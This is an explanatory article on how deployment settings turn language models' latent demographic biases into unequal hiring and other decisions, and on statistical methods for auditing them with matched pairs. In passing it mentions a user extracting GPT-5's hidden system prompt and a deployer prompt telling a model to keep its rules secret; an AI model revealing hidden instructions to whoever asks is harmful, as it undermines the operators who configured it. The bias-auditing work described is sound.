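# How deployment settings turn a language model's latent biases into outcomes, and how to test for it

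## Latent biases and the settings that surround a deployed model

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Organisations use these models to screen job applicants, moderate posts, answer customers and write stories. A model can pick up stereotypes from the text it learns from, and later training can weaken, strengthen or reverse them. A *latent bias* is a model's tendency, visible only under some prompts or settings, to treat or portray groups of people differently. Whether this bias affects people depends on the *deployment configuration*, which is everything a product puts around the model, including written instructions, stored user data, filters and the rule that turns an answer into a decision.

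Two companies usually share control of that configuration. The *provider* trains the model and serves it to others. The *deployer* builds it into an application.

### One résumé and the settings it meets

Suppose an applicant for an analyst's job uploads a résumé to an employer's website. The employer bought its screening tool from a software vendor, which is the deployer here, and the tool sends each résumé to a provider's model. Before the résumé, the model receives a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions usually hidden from the user. In this case the prompt describes the task, the vacancy and perhaps the company, and including the company can change who gets through.

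The provider may add its own instructions above the deployer's. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, showed this with a small experiment on OpenAI's model. He asked GPT-5 for the current date through the developer interface, and it answered correctly. He then added a system prompt telling it to speak French, and it gave the date in French, so his prompt was added to the hidden one and did not replace it. Another user extracted what looked like the full hidden text, including a default answer length, though Willison could not confirm it.

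OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions from OpenAI, developers and users have different levels of authority, and that a model should follow the higher one when two conflict. The October 2026 revision keeps this order and adds guidance on how memories of earlier conversations should inform the model's view of what a person wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). It also puts more weight on judgment in situations that instructions don't address, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. A hiring prompt that doesn't mention race or disability creates such a situation. Because the Spec describes only what OpenAI intends, testers still have to find out what a model does.

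The résumé meets further settings on its way to a decision:

| Setting | Effect on the application | Who controls it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's instructions | Add standing text to each request | Provider | Provider; the deployer at best in part |
| Deployer's system prompt | Describes the task, the job and the criteria | Deployer, sometimes with other developers | The author of each part; rarely the applicant |
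| Stored or retrieved data | Adds the job posting, past applications or a remembered profile | Deployer, or the provider where it runs the memory | Whoever keeps the records |
| Sampling settings | Fix how much chance enters the answer and whether the model reasons first | Deployer, within the provider's limits | Deployer and provider |
| Output format | Demands a yes or no, a score, a ranking or a written assessment | Deployer | Deployer; often the employer |
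| Safety filter | Blocks or changes text on its way in or out | Provider, deployer or both | The operator; others may notice only a refusal |
| Cut-off | Turns a score into an interview or a rejection | Employer or deployer | Employer or deployer |
| Human reviewer | Accepts, overrules or ignores the recommendation | Employer | Employer |

At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and a sampling setting called temperature controls how the software picks among them. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable one, so the same résumé should get the same decision each time. At higher temperatures, it picks at random, so a borderline applicant may pass on one run and fail on the next.

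The last column matters as much as the third. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position is Power* that providers, deployers and third-party developers can each add instructions without seeing what the others wrote, so nobody may have the complete set. Asking the model is not a reliable remedy, since Microsoft's suggested prompt for deployers on its Azure service told the model to decline to reveal its rules. The applicant sees only a rejection email. Legal responsibility for that rejection is a separate question from who controlled the setting behind it.

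### The outcome gap

An *outcome* is whatever a tester chooses to measure at the end of this path or at some point along it, such as a "yes", a score, an interview or an adjective in a written assessment. This choice determines which kind of harm the test can find. *Allocative harm* is the unequal distribution of jobs, money or services, as when the product rejects disabled applicants more often than others with the same record. *Representational harm* is unequal or stereotyped portrayal, as when the product describes disabled applicants as brave where it describes others as competent. This second kind of harm can occur even when everyone gets an interview.

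For an outcome Y and a configuration c, the *outcome gap* between groups A and B is

G(c) = E[Y | group A, c] − E[Y | group B, c]

where E stands for the average. If Y is 1 for an interview and 0 for a rejection, each average is simply an interview rate, and G is the difference between the two rates. Among real applicants the groups may also differ in qualifications, which would enter the gap. Testers therefore often use *matched pairs*, two inputs identical except for a cue to group membership such as a name.

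*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is an unusually complete example because it states almost the full configuration. In the system prompt, the researchers told the model that it was an HR hiring manager and had to answer with one lowercase word, "yes" or "no", on whether the candidate should get a phone screen. They set the temperature to zero and switched off hidden reasoning where a model had it. From 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs, they built 24,024 pairs of profiles with the same education, work history, age and gender, one with a distinctively White name and one with a distinctively Black name. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, only the White-named candidate got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named candidate did in 443. In all other pairs, both candidates got the same answer, so the gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points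 in favour of White names.

That figure applies only to GPT-3.5-turbo with that prompt, format and settings. G may change when c changes, so a model has no single bias figure. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, changed one setting, whether the model reasons before it answers. They used a word association test from *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The model receives a shuffled list of, say, career words and family words and has to write "Ben" or "Julia" after each. A score of 1 means the model gave every word the name that fits the stereotype, 0 means an even split, and −1 means a complete reversal. Across fifteen stereotypes, with fifty runs of each, Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.59 with reasoning off and 0.18 with it on. Gemini 2.5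 Flash's average barely changed, from 0.52 with reasoning off to 0.49 with it on.

The comparison is cleanest for those two models because their reasoning can be switched on and off. For OpenAI, the researchers had to compare GPT-4.1 with a different model, o3, so the fall from 0.41 to 0.13 may partly reflect other differences between them. Llama 3.3 has no reasoning switch, so they asked for step-by-step reasoning in the prompt and found no change. Word lists are also only indirect evidence of bias in decisions such as job offers. Still, an auditor who tested Claude with reasoning on would have reported less than a third of the bias that a deployer gets with it off.

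### Where latent biases come from

A model first learns from a very large body of text, including which words tend to occur together. If the text often pairs a group with a trait, the model learns the association even if no one stated it as a belief. Further training, called *post-training*, then teaches the model to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. In hiring, evidence suggests that post-training strengthens these associations, though one might expect it to weaken them.

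*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models, 20 with post-training and 9 without, on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, the researchers generated 100 candidate profiles from public labour-market data and turned them into résumés. Each résumé had eight versions, one for every combination of gender (male or female), race (White or Black) and disability status (disabled or not), which were stated in a block near the top. A model then read the job requirements and two résumés and chose a candidate by answering "1" or "2". It did so 70,800 times. The two candidates always differed in qualifications, so the researchers used a regression to separate the effects of education, experience, grades and skills on a model's choices from the effects of group membership.

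The models with post-training favoured women and Black candidates and disfavoured disabled ones. Human employers behave differently, judging by a pooled analysis of 169 earlier experiments in which researchers sent out fictitious applications:

| Comparison | Models after post-training | Human employers | Growth of the effect through post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women against men | 13% more often chosen | 4% more positive responses | 396% |
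| Black against White candidates | 9% more often chosen | 32% fewer positive responses | 413% |
| Disabled against non-disabled candidates | 6% less often chosen | 41% fewer positive responses | 152% |

An advantage of 13% means that a woman would win about 53 of 100 contests against a man with the same qualifications. This effect is small in a single contest, but it is about as large as the effect of an additional year of education in these models. Every post-trained model favoured women, and the direction of the racial bias was also consistent, with two exceptions. The direction of the disability bias varied between models, so the penalty is an average of effects in both directions.

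The last column comes from ten pairs of models that share an architecture and differ in post-training. Before post-training, the models chose almost at random and hardly responded to qualifications. Post-training also raised the weight on every qualification, by 235% to 352%, so much of the growth in the column comes from models starting to use the résumé at all. The advantages of women and Black candidates grew somewhat faster than the weights on qualifications, while the disability penalty grew more slowly. That penalty still more than doubled in absolute terms, which is what a disabled applicant would experience.

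Wang and colleagues looked for a cause in the training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their sample whose training data is fully public. Among about 110,000 safety-related examples, those about how people treat or perceive a group covered disability 22% less often than gender and 33% less often than race. For examples in favor of a group's equal standing, the gaps were 34% and 40%. This is consistent with the results, but nobody has yet retrained a model on a corrected mix of data to see whether the penalty goes away.

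The biases also depended on the résumé's content. When a candidate had no work history, women's advantage shrank and the disability penalty rose by about two thirds. A product that screens school leavers could therefore show a larger disability gap than the same product screening experienced staff.

The comparison with employers needs some care. In the human experiments, an employer usually received a fictitious application among real ones and decided whether to reply, and in many of them the only cue to race was a name. The models had to choose between two candidates whose résumés stated their race, which few real résumés do. The human figure for race also varies widely between studies. One large experiment with Fortune 500 firms, which the researchers cite as a check, found a gap about a quarter as large on their scale. The direction of bias is reversed in the models whichever human figure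 is used, but the size of the reversal depends on that figure.

Gao and colleagues reach a compatible result using names alone. Of the thirteen models in their audit released in 2024 or later, none significantly favoured White names. Seven favoured Black names by between 0.6 and 3.0 percentage points, two more favoured them by margins that were not significant after correction for the number of models tested, and four showed no significant gap. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve newer models tested favoured women, by as much as 5.8 points in the case of Claude 3 Haiku.

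Gao and colleagues call this a reversal across model generations and suggest post-training as the reason. The audit cannot establish either claim, since it includes only one model from 2023 and none without post-training. Differences within a single family are also large. Llama 3.1 8B had the widest racial gap among the newer models, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B, released four months later, had almost none. The audit does show that a deployer who relies on a finding from an older model may get the direction of the bias wrong. An average gap of zero can also mislead, because many individual decisions may depend on the name but cancel out. In Llama 3.1 8B, the name changed the verdict in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of them, but the net gap was only 3 points.

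### Fair answers and unequal decisions

Asking a model directly about fairness would not reveal these biases. Bai and colleagues first gave GPT-4 existing tests of this kind, and its results were nearly faultless. When a question gave too little information to single out a person from either group, 98% of GPT-4's answers pointed this out. It also disagreed overwhelmingly with statements such as "women are bad at managing people".

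They then gave eight post-trained models the word association test, along with decision tasks that never mention fairness. In one task, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a White and a Black job candidate, then had to recommend one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial post. It more often recommended the Black candidate for the secretarial post. In another, Julia and Ben were each to lead a workshop, and Julia tended to get the one on weddings and Ben the one on management. For 19 of the 21 stereotypes, decisions leaned significantly in one direction, mostly against the marginalised group, with sexual orientation as an exception. Later models still seem to have these associations. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026) repeated the word test on medical themes and found an average score of 0.45 for ChatGPT-4o and 0.47 for DeepSeek-Chat.

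*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) helps explain how one model can reject racist associations when asked about them and still make them. It compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. When asked directly whether it agreed with links between "black" and negative words, guilt or weapons, the original model agreed in about 50% of cases and the post-trained one in 8%. When asked only to pair words, the original model gave the negative word to "black" 64% of the time and the post-trained one 91% (an even split would be 50%). Measurements inside a smaller Llama 3 model suggest that after post-training it processes "black" in such lists as a colour, so its training against racist output doesn't take effect. When the researchers altered the model's internal state so that it represented the words as races, the biased pairings fell from 97% to 71%.

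Linking the colour black with bad things may not reflect a judgment about people. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colour words, the post-trained model gave the negative word to the Black name only 38.5% of the time, less than an even split. Résumés carry names, so the 91% figure is a poor predictor of what a hiring product would do. The finding is more useful for the mechanism it suggests, which is that post-training may suppress a bias only where the model detects that race is at issue.

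Bai and colleagues report that stronger word associations correlated with more discriminatory decisions, but they measured this by putting both tasks in one prompt, so GPT-4's word list was already in its context when it made the decision. They also wrote the decision tasks to mirror the word lists, and they acknowledge that this limits how well the results generalize to ordinary use.

The most practical result from Bai and colleagues is that much of GPT-4's bias disappeared when it judged one person at a time with a yes or no. The remaining bias was mainly a tendency not to assign members of the majority group to unfavourable roles. The form of the question may partly explain why studies seem to conflict over race. Gao and colleagues asked about single candidates and mostly found no gap or a gap in favour of Black names, whereas Bai and colleagues had models divide two roles between two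 people. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus had the strongest overall decision bias in Bai's test, while the smaller Claude 3 Haiku showed no significant racial gap in Gao's. Because these are different models, the form of the question may not fully account for the contrast. Still, a vendor whose product sorts applicants into roles would learn little about the product's bias from a test that asks for a yes or no on each applicant.

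## Choosing an outcome and building a matched test

Before building any inputs, a tester has to decide which of the product's outputs to measure, because a product can look biased on one output but not on another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) followed the same applicants through three steps of a simulated hiring process. They took 2,484 public résumés without names and made twelve versions of each, presenting the applicant as a man and as a woman from each of six groups (White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Arab and Native American). Work history, education and skills were the same in all twelve. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) read every version twice, once as a recruiter under time pressure and once as a senior HR expert with fairness training. In each role, the model estimated a salary, recommended ten job titles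 and wrote a short recommendation.

### One applicant, three outputs

The average salary estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role. The gap was modest, at 0.98% to 2.82% of the female average, or $756 to $2,715 a year, and it stayed positive under 48 different ways of cleaning and averaging the data.

The job lists for men and women differed much more, but in a small check they differed no more than two lists generated from an identical prompt. Keita and colleagues measured overlap as the number of titles two lists share divided by the number of distinct titles across the two lists, so 1 means the same titles and 0 means none in common. With GPT-4o-mini as the recruiter, the top five titles for a man and a woman with the same résumé had an overlap of only 0.37, and the other models' lists overlapped less. The check used GPT-4o-mini and only eight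 résumés. Two answers to an identical prompt had an overlap of 0.52, and answers for a man and a woman had an overlap of 0.53, so gender made no detectable difference, but the check didn't cover the other four models. In the main test, the kind of work did differ slightly, with a managerial title at the top of the list 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points more often for men.

The written recommendations used more warm words for women and more assertive words for men, in every model and both roles. Much of this difference arose because the researchers had put words such as "empathetic" into the women's résumés and "decisive" into the men's, and the models repeated them. When the researchers deleted the inserted adjectives from both recommendations in a pair, the difference in warmth under the recruiter role, measured as a share of all adjectives, fell from a range of 1.0 to 2.3 percentage points to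 a range of 0 to 1.3. Only DeepSeek kept most of its difference.

An auditor who looked only at job titles would have reported almost nothing, and one who looked only at the recommendations might have blamed the models for words they had copied. The outcome to test should depend on what the product does. If a tool passes or rejects applicants, the outcome is whether an applicant passes. If it produces a score, the outcome also depends on the employer's cut-off. In content moderation, a post either breaks the rules or doesn't, so testers count errors. If a recruiter reads the model's written assessment, testers should test its wording separately.

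The outcome also needs an exact definition. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical model repeatedly on the same invented patients. Its answers varied most on whether to urge caution with controlled substances, and the prompt gave no criteria for that output. Some of that variation may reflect an unclear question. Testers should also decide beforehand how to treat refusals and unreadable answers, and count them for each group, since dropping them can hide a difference between groups.

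### Separating the name from the description

The salary gap is a response to everything that differed between the male and female versions. Each résumé had a header with a name, an honorific and pronouns. It also had gender-coded descriptors: an opening adjective, a leadership phrase and a sentence that mentions colleagues. To separate the header from the descriptors, Keita and colleagues drew 300 résumés at random and added crossed versions, with a man's header on the female-coded descriptors and a woman's header on the male-coded ones. Four models estimated salaries for White and Black versions of these résumés. The effects below are percentages of the average estimate for the original female versions:

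| Model | Recruiter: male header | Recruiter: male-coded descriptors | HR expert: male header | HR expert: male-coded descriptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 (not significant) | +1.03 | −0.19 (not significant) | +1.49 |
| DeepSeek | +1.47 | +1.03 | +0.45 (not significant) | +1.51 |
| Llama | +1.33 | +2.34 | +1.99 | +1.68 |
| Mistral | +1.19 | +2.48 | +0.47 (not significant) | +2.85 |

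The male-coded descriptors raised the estimate in all eight cases, and the male header did so in four. In those four, the header accounted for 32% to 59% of the combined gap. A test that swapped only names and pronouns would probably have found no bias in GPT-4o-mini, although its salary estimates depend on how people describe men and women.

Changing only the header isolates the effect of group membership more cleanly. Changing the descriptors as well may be closer to real applications, in which women and men often receive different descriptions, but a phrase such as "business leader" can also be a legitimate reason for a higher salary. A language model wrote the descriptors, and no human raters checked how gendered they sound. A single figure that combines the effects of header and descriptors is therefore hard to interpret. A crossed test, which varies the two independently, can separate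 their effects with fairly little effort, using a few hundred résumés.

### Building the pairs

A matched test starts with a cue that the product would receive in real use. An explicit label such as "Black woman" is unambiguous, but most résumés contain no such label, and a model that ignores the label may still react to a name or a postcode. Names are more realistic but less precise, because they also suggest class, age or citizenship. It helps to ask the models which group they infer. When Keita and colleagues asked, four models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the White versions 8%. The models mostly answered that they couldn't tell for the White versions, so this study's comparisons with "White" applicants are closer to comparisons with applicants of no stated group.

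Each group needs many names, because with only one you can't tell a reaction to the group from a reaction to that name. Keita and colleagues used between 670 and 1,452 different full names per group and put each on at most 12 résumés.

Everything else has to stay the same, including the length and position of the cue, the system prompt and the sampling settings. A program should compare the two versions of each pair and reject any pair that differs in anything else. In a pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues, two comparisons looked like bias in decisions about controlled substances. The researchers discarded both because the reference patient's prompt was worded differently at that step. Someone had reissued it after the model declined the first request. Testers should also run the two versions close together in time and in random order, since a provider can change a hosted model without notice.

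Finally, the test needs cases near the *decision boundary*, where the model's answer changes from no to yes. A name may shift a model's inclination only slightly, which won't change the decision for an applicant far above or below the boundary. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) measured such a shift by having the model Qwen3-32B decide whether a biography belonged to a professor or a nurse, and reading out the internal score behind each choice. Changing the biography's gender to female lowered the score for "professor" by about 0.5. But scores typically varied by 15 to 20 between biographies, so very few were close enough to the boundary for the answer to change.

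In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence in a setting with higher stakes. They wrote 15 emergency calls, each in two versions that differed in one cue to religion, gender or race. Eleven models assigned each call one of five priority levels, from no police response to an immediate specialised one. Each model received each version 30 times in each language, English and Mandarin, for a total of 19,800 outputs. In the six calls about violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage-taking, the average absolute gap between versions was 0.015 levels. In the nine calls with ambiguous severity, such as one about an abandoned bag, it was 0.207. Every gap of half a level or more came from an ambiguous call, so a test with only clear emergencies would have found no gap that large in any of the eleven models.

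The contrast may be somewhat overstated. The researchers seem to have grouped the calls after seeing the results, and an average that ignores direction counts random variation as bias. They also ran the models at temperature zero with ten phrasings, each three times, so the 30 runs are not 30 independent observations. But random variation probably doesn't explain the clearest case. When the English call about the man who left a bag in the subway included a cue suggesting he was Muslim, nine of the eleven models gave it a higher priority, and the average across all eleven rose by 0.385 levels. In a call about a man loitering near a monument, the same kind of cue lowered the average priority by 0.233, so pooling the two calls would have hidden much of both effects.

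A tester can find borderline cases by running each résumé several times without any group cue and keeping those that sometimes pass and sometimes fail. The test then needs new runs. It should also include a representative sample of ordinary cases, because borderline cases alone exaggerate the overall gap. If a tenth of applicants are borderline, with a 20-point gap among them and none among the rest, the overall gap is 2 points.

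### Analysing the results

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 matched pairs through a résumé screener, each with one name from group A and one from group B. The screener selects 330 applicants as A and 300 as B. The pairs break down as follows:

| | Selected as B | Rejected as B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected as A | 260 | 70 | 330 |
| Rejected as A | 40 | 630 | 670 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

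Only the 70 pairs selected solely as A and the 40 selected solely as B contain information about the gap. Writing b for the 70, c for the 40 and n for the number of pairs, the outcome gap is

G = (b − c) / n = (70 − 40) / 1,000 = 3 percentage points

Its standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, is

√[(b + c) − (b − c)² / n] / n = √109.1 / 1,000 ≈ 1.04 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from about 1 to 5 points. Matching makes the interval much narrower. If the A and B applicants had been two unrelated groups of 1,000 people with the same selection rates, it would run from about −1 to 7 points, and the tester couldn't rule out a gap of zero.

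The *flip rate* is the share of pairs in which the decision changes in either direction, here (70 + 40) / 1,000, or 11%. It measures how often the decision depends on the name, including changes in opposite directions that cancel out in the gap. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) uses the flip rate to compare 18 models on 3,000 real call-centre transcripts and treats a lower rate as better.

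*McNemar's test* asks whether the flips lean towards one group by more than chance would explain. If the name gave neither group an advantage, each flip would be equally likely to favour A or B, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 30² / 110 ≈ 8.2

Values above 3.84 occur about 5% of the time by chance, and values of 8.2 or more about 0.4% of the time. An exact version of the test, which is better when there are few flips, calculates the coin-toss probability directly and gives about 0.6% here.

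These formulas assume that the pairs are independent. A thousand pairs made by putting ten pairs of names on each of 100 résumés contain less information than a thousand independent pairs, because the ten results for one résumé tend to be similar. The audit by Gao and colleagues has the same structure, with an average of four pairs per job posting. In such cases, the tester should first average the results within each résumé or posting, or use a method that treats each one as a cluster.

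### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The *impact ratio* divides one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. In the example it is 0.300 / 0.330, or 0.91. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978, gave employers a rule of thumb called the *four-fifths rule*. A ratio below 0.8 generally counted as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The screener in the example would pass, even though its gap is statistically significant. However, the guidelines said that smaller differences could also count.

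The ratio depends heavily on how selective the product is. A 3-point gap gives a ratio of 0.91 when the rates are 33% and 30%, but 0.40 when they are 5% and 2%. The agencies also intended the rule for an employer's actual applicants, who may differ in qualifications. In a matched test the qualifications are identical, so a ratio of 0.91 is harder to excuse than it would be among real applicants.

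Among real applicants, the impact ratio is often imprecise. In the example, the 95% interval is about 0.85 to 0.97 with matched pairs, but it would be about 0.80 to 1.03 with unrelated groups of the same size. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes a hiring study whose impact ratios were too imprecise for strong conclusions. When the researchers changed only names and pronouns in the application materials, they could establish that eleven models rated women and minority applicants slightly higher than White men.

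### How many pairs a test needs

A test can miss a real gap if it is too small. For a gap g and a flip rate f, the number of pairs needed is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × f / g²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. For a 3-point gap at a flip rate of 11%, the tester needs about 960 pairs, so the example's 1,000 are just enough. A 1-point gap requires 7.84 × 0.11 / 0.01², or about 8,600 pairs. A vendor who reports "no significant difference" from a few hundred pairs has therefore ruled out only large gaps. The report should include the confidence interval, which shows what size of gap is still plausible.

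The required sample size is proportional to the flip rate, so reducing random flips allows a smaller test. Running each version five times and taking the majority answer can reduce them, and this removed 39% of the self-disagreement in the main model that Bellibatlu and colleagues studied. But this tests a product that takes a majority vote, which the product on sale may not do.

### Random flips and sensitivity to wording

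Some decisions flip between runs of the same prompt, so not every flip in a matched test is caused by the group. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often this happens by running 16 invented patient cases ten times each, unchanged, and comparing six yes-or-no decisions between runs. Decisions from their main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, differed in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate varied from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for caution with controlled substances. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, with no clear relation to size or vendor. Setting the temperature to zero removed the differences in three of four models running on the researchers' own computer, but a hosted model's decisions still differed 2.3% of the time.

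These random flips make the flip rate a poor measure of bias. Suppose a résumé passes half the time under name B. Two runs with name B then disagree 50% of the time. If name A raises the chance of passing to 60%, a run with A and a run with B also disagree 50% of the time (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5). The name has given A a 10-point advantage without changing the flip rate at all. In general, as Bellibatlu and colleagues derive, the expected flip rate for a case is

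½ (self-disagreement under A + self-disagreement under B) + (difference in the chance of selection)²

Because the difference between groups is squared, a 10-point difference adds only 1 point to the flip rate. A flip rate no higher than the noise is therefore not evidence of fairness. Noise alone can also produce a high flip rate, so a high rate is not evidence of bias. McNemar's test still works because random flips are equally likely to favour either group.

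Testers should measure how often the model disagrees with itself under both names, for each outcome and with the settings of the deployed product. The noise tends to come from a minority of cases. Over ten runs of the clinical test, 21 of the 96 combinations of patient and decision produced all the disagreement. Cases near the boundary therefore make a test more sensitive but also noisier, which is a reason to run them more often.

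Repeating an identical prompt doesn't measure how a model reacts to harmless changes in wording. DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence instead. They then re-examined medical triage questions on which earlier researchers had reported effects of gender and writing style. The edit's effect exceeded the noise from repeated prompts in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase. The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit it is compared with, because longer edits change more answers.

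This is a strong argument against reading a raw flip rate as sensitivity to gender, but a weaker one against a consistent gap between groups. The triage test had only 100 cases, so it could easily miss small effects, and a paraphrase may change the meaning a little, which would raise the baseline flip rate and make those effects even harder to detect. A paraphrase can also cause as many flips as a name without favouring anyone. In the professor and nurse test, for example, changing the gender caused only 0.7 percentage points more flips than a paraphrase, but the internal score shifted clearly in one direction. If hundreds of different names from one group lose more often than hundreds from another, the effects of individual names should largely average out, unless the names in a group share some feature such as length.

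The same caution applies when a second model grades texts for bias. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) compares each grader's verdict on a corrupted text with the same grader's verdict on the clean version. It counts changes from "no bias" to "bias" separately from the reverse, because a grader that errs mostly in one direction would create or erase a gap.

### Testing many groups and outcomes

An audit usually involves several comparisons. If a tester makes 15 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no gap exists, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Yang and colleagues applied it to groups of 12 comparisons, so a result needed a p-value below about 0.4%. Only 5 of their 120 triage results met that threshold. All five came from making the patient's language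 more colourful, and none concerned gender.

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm, so it misses more real gaps. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported results. The tester sorts the p-values (the probabilities of a result at least as extreme by chance) from smallest to largest and compares the k-th of m p-values with 5% × k / m. The largest p-value at or below its threshold counts as significant, together with all smaller ones. For example, suppose five tests give p-values of 0.002, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.01, so only the smallest counts as significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three count.

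Keita and colleagues used this procedure on 555 salary comparisons for each role. Guey and colleagues tested 330 combinations of model, call and language and do not describe a correction, so a single result marked as significant among them deserves little weight. Corrections work only if the tester counts every comparison, including those that found no effect. It is safest to name one main outcome and one main comparison before running the test, and to treat the other results as leads for a follow-up.

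### Generic benchmarks and tests of applications

A deployer might hope to use a published bias benchmark instead of building a matched test. These benchmarks ask every model the same questions so that their scores can be compared. One widely used benchmark is the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ). Each item describes a short situation involving two people and asks a question about them, with "not enough information" as one of the three possible answers. Google and Anthropic have both reported BBQ results for their models.

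Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, tested whether such scores predict behaviour in use. They gave seven models short artificial tests of gender and occupation, such as whether a model predicts "he" or "she" after the name of a job. They then asked the same models for bedtime stories, user profiles for product research and exercises for English learners, all about people in 40 occupations. They applied three measures of bias to both kinds of task. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one looked least biased on all three measures in the artificial tests. In the realistic tasks, it was least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected on average from picking a size at random.

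The study covers old models and one kind of bias, and the researchers wrote the realistic prompts themselves. But later work has found similar results. GPT-4 was nearly faultless on Bai and colleagues' explicit tests but still made stereotyped decisions. Keita and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Sorokovikova and colleagues in which bias was negligible in benchmark answers and strongest in advice on salary negotiations.

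*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that benchmark scores measured through a model's API, the interface for developers, do not reliably carry over to its chatbot interface. The paper's random sample of 200 BBQ items also included only three on disability and two on religion, far too few to draw conclusions about either.

Lum and colleagues also found little agreement among the results of the three writing tasks, so replacing a benchmark with just any realistic task wouldn't solve the problem. Results seem to carry over better between variants of one task. In the Wharton study, the small advantage of women and minority applicants persisted when the researchers reworded the prompts or removed the interview transcripts. A benchmark can still point to a problem worth testing, but a good score is weak evidence that a résumé screener treats applicants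 alike.

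## Testing the instructions in the system prompt

A matched test holds the system prompt constant, so its result applies only to that prompt. An employer who buys the product will often change the prompt, adding a company description, a rule about how many people to interview and perhaps a sentence against discrimination. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) measures how such additions affect the outcome gap.

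The experiment used about 120 real résumés from IT workers, each in four versions (Black man, Black woman, White man, White woman) with different names, pronouns and email addresses. In the prompt, the model was a "candidate screening agent" that had to decide whether to interview the applicant. Every prompt also contained one of four anti-bias instructions. The *legal reminder* is a short note that discrimination by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal. The *two-way warning* is more emphatic, and rules out favouring disadvantaged groups as well as discriminating against them. Under the *assumption check*, the model must verify that a missing requirement is really necessary for the job. The *neutrality statement* is several paragraphs long and includes a warning that favouring any race replaces one bias with another.

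This bare prompt resembles those in earlier studies, where such instructions had nearly removed race and gender gaps. Karvonen and Marks then made it more realistic by naming Meta as the employer, listing three office locations and pasting in the culture text from the company's careers page. In some runs they added a selectivity rule, telling the model that more than 200 people had applied for ten interviews and that only applicants in roughly the top 10% should pass. They also compared a plain "Yes" or "No" answer with a form of *rationale prompting*, in which the model wrote one or two sentences of reasoning before giving its verdict.

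### Company text, reasoning and selectivity

The table gives the racial gap in percentage points, averaged over the four anti-bias instructions, with the share of all applicants that the model accepted in brackets. Every gap favours Black applicants.

| Configuration | Claude | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt, yes or no | 1.1 (84%) | 0.5 (80%) | 1.1 (75%) |
| Meta's text, yes or no | 8.9 (68%) | 8.4 (49%) | 6.6 (59%) |
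| Meta's text, reasoning first | 2.4 (84%) | 0.1 (87%) | 3.8 (80%) |
| Meta's text, reasoning first, selectivity rule | 7.8 (62%) | 7.4 (47%) | 4.6 (20%) |

An auditor who tested only the bare prompt would have passed all three models on racial bias. Adding Meta's text to the prompt produced a gap of 6 to 9 points between races. Reasoning removed most of that gap, but the selectivity rule brought it back.

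This pattern is clearest in Gemini. In GPT-4o, the gap with reasoning was almost 4 points, and the selectivity rule added less than one. The Claude column combines two models because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under the selectivity rule, and the researchers replaced it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their detailed results list Claude 3.5 Sonnet for both rows with reasoning, so the fall from 8.9 to 2.4 points may be partly due to the change of model.

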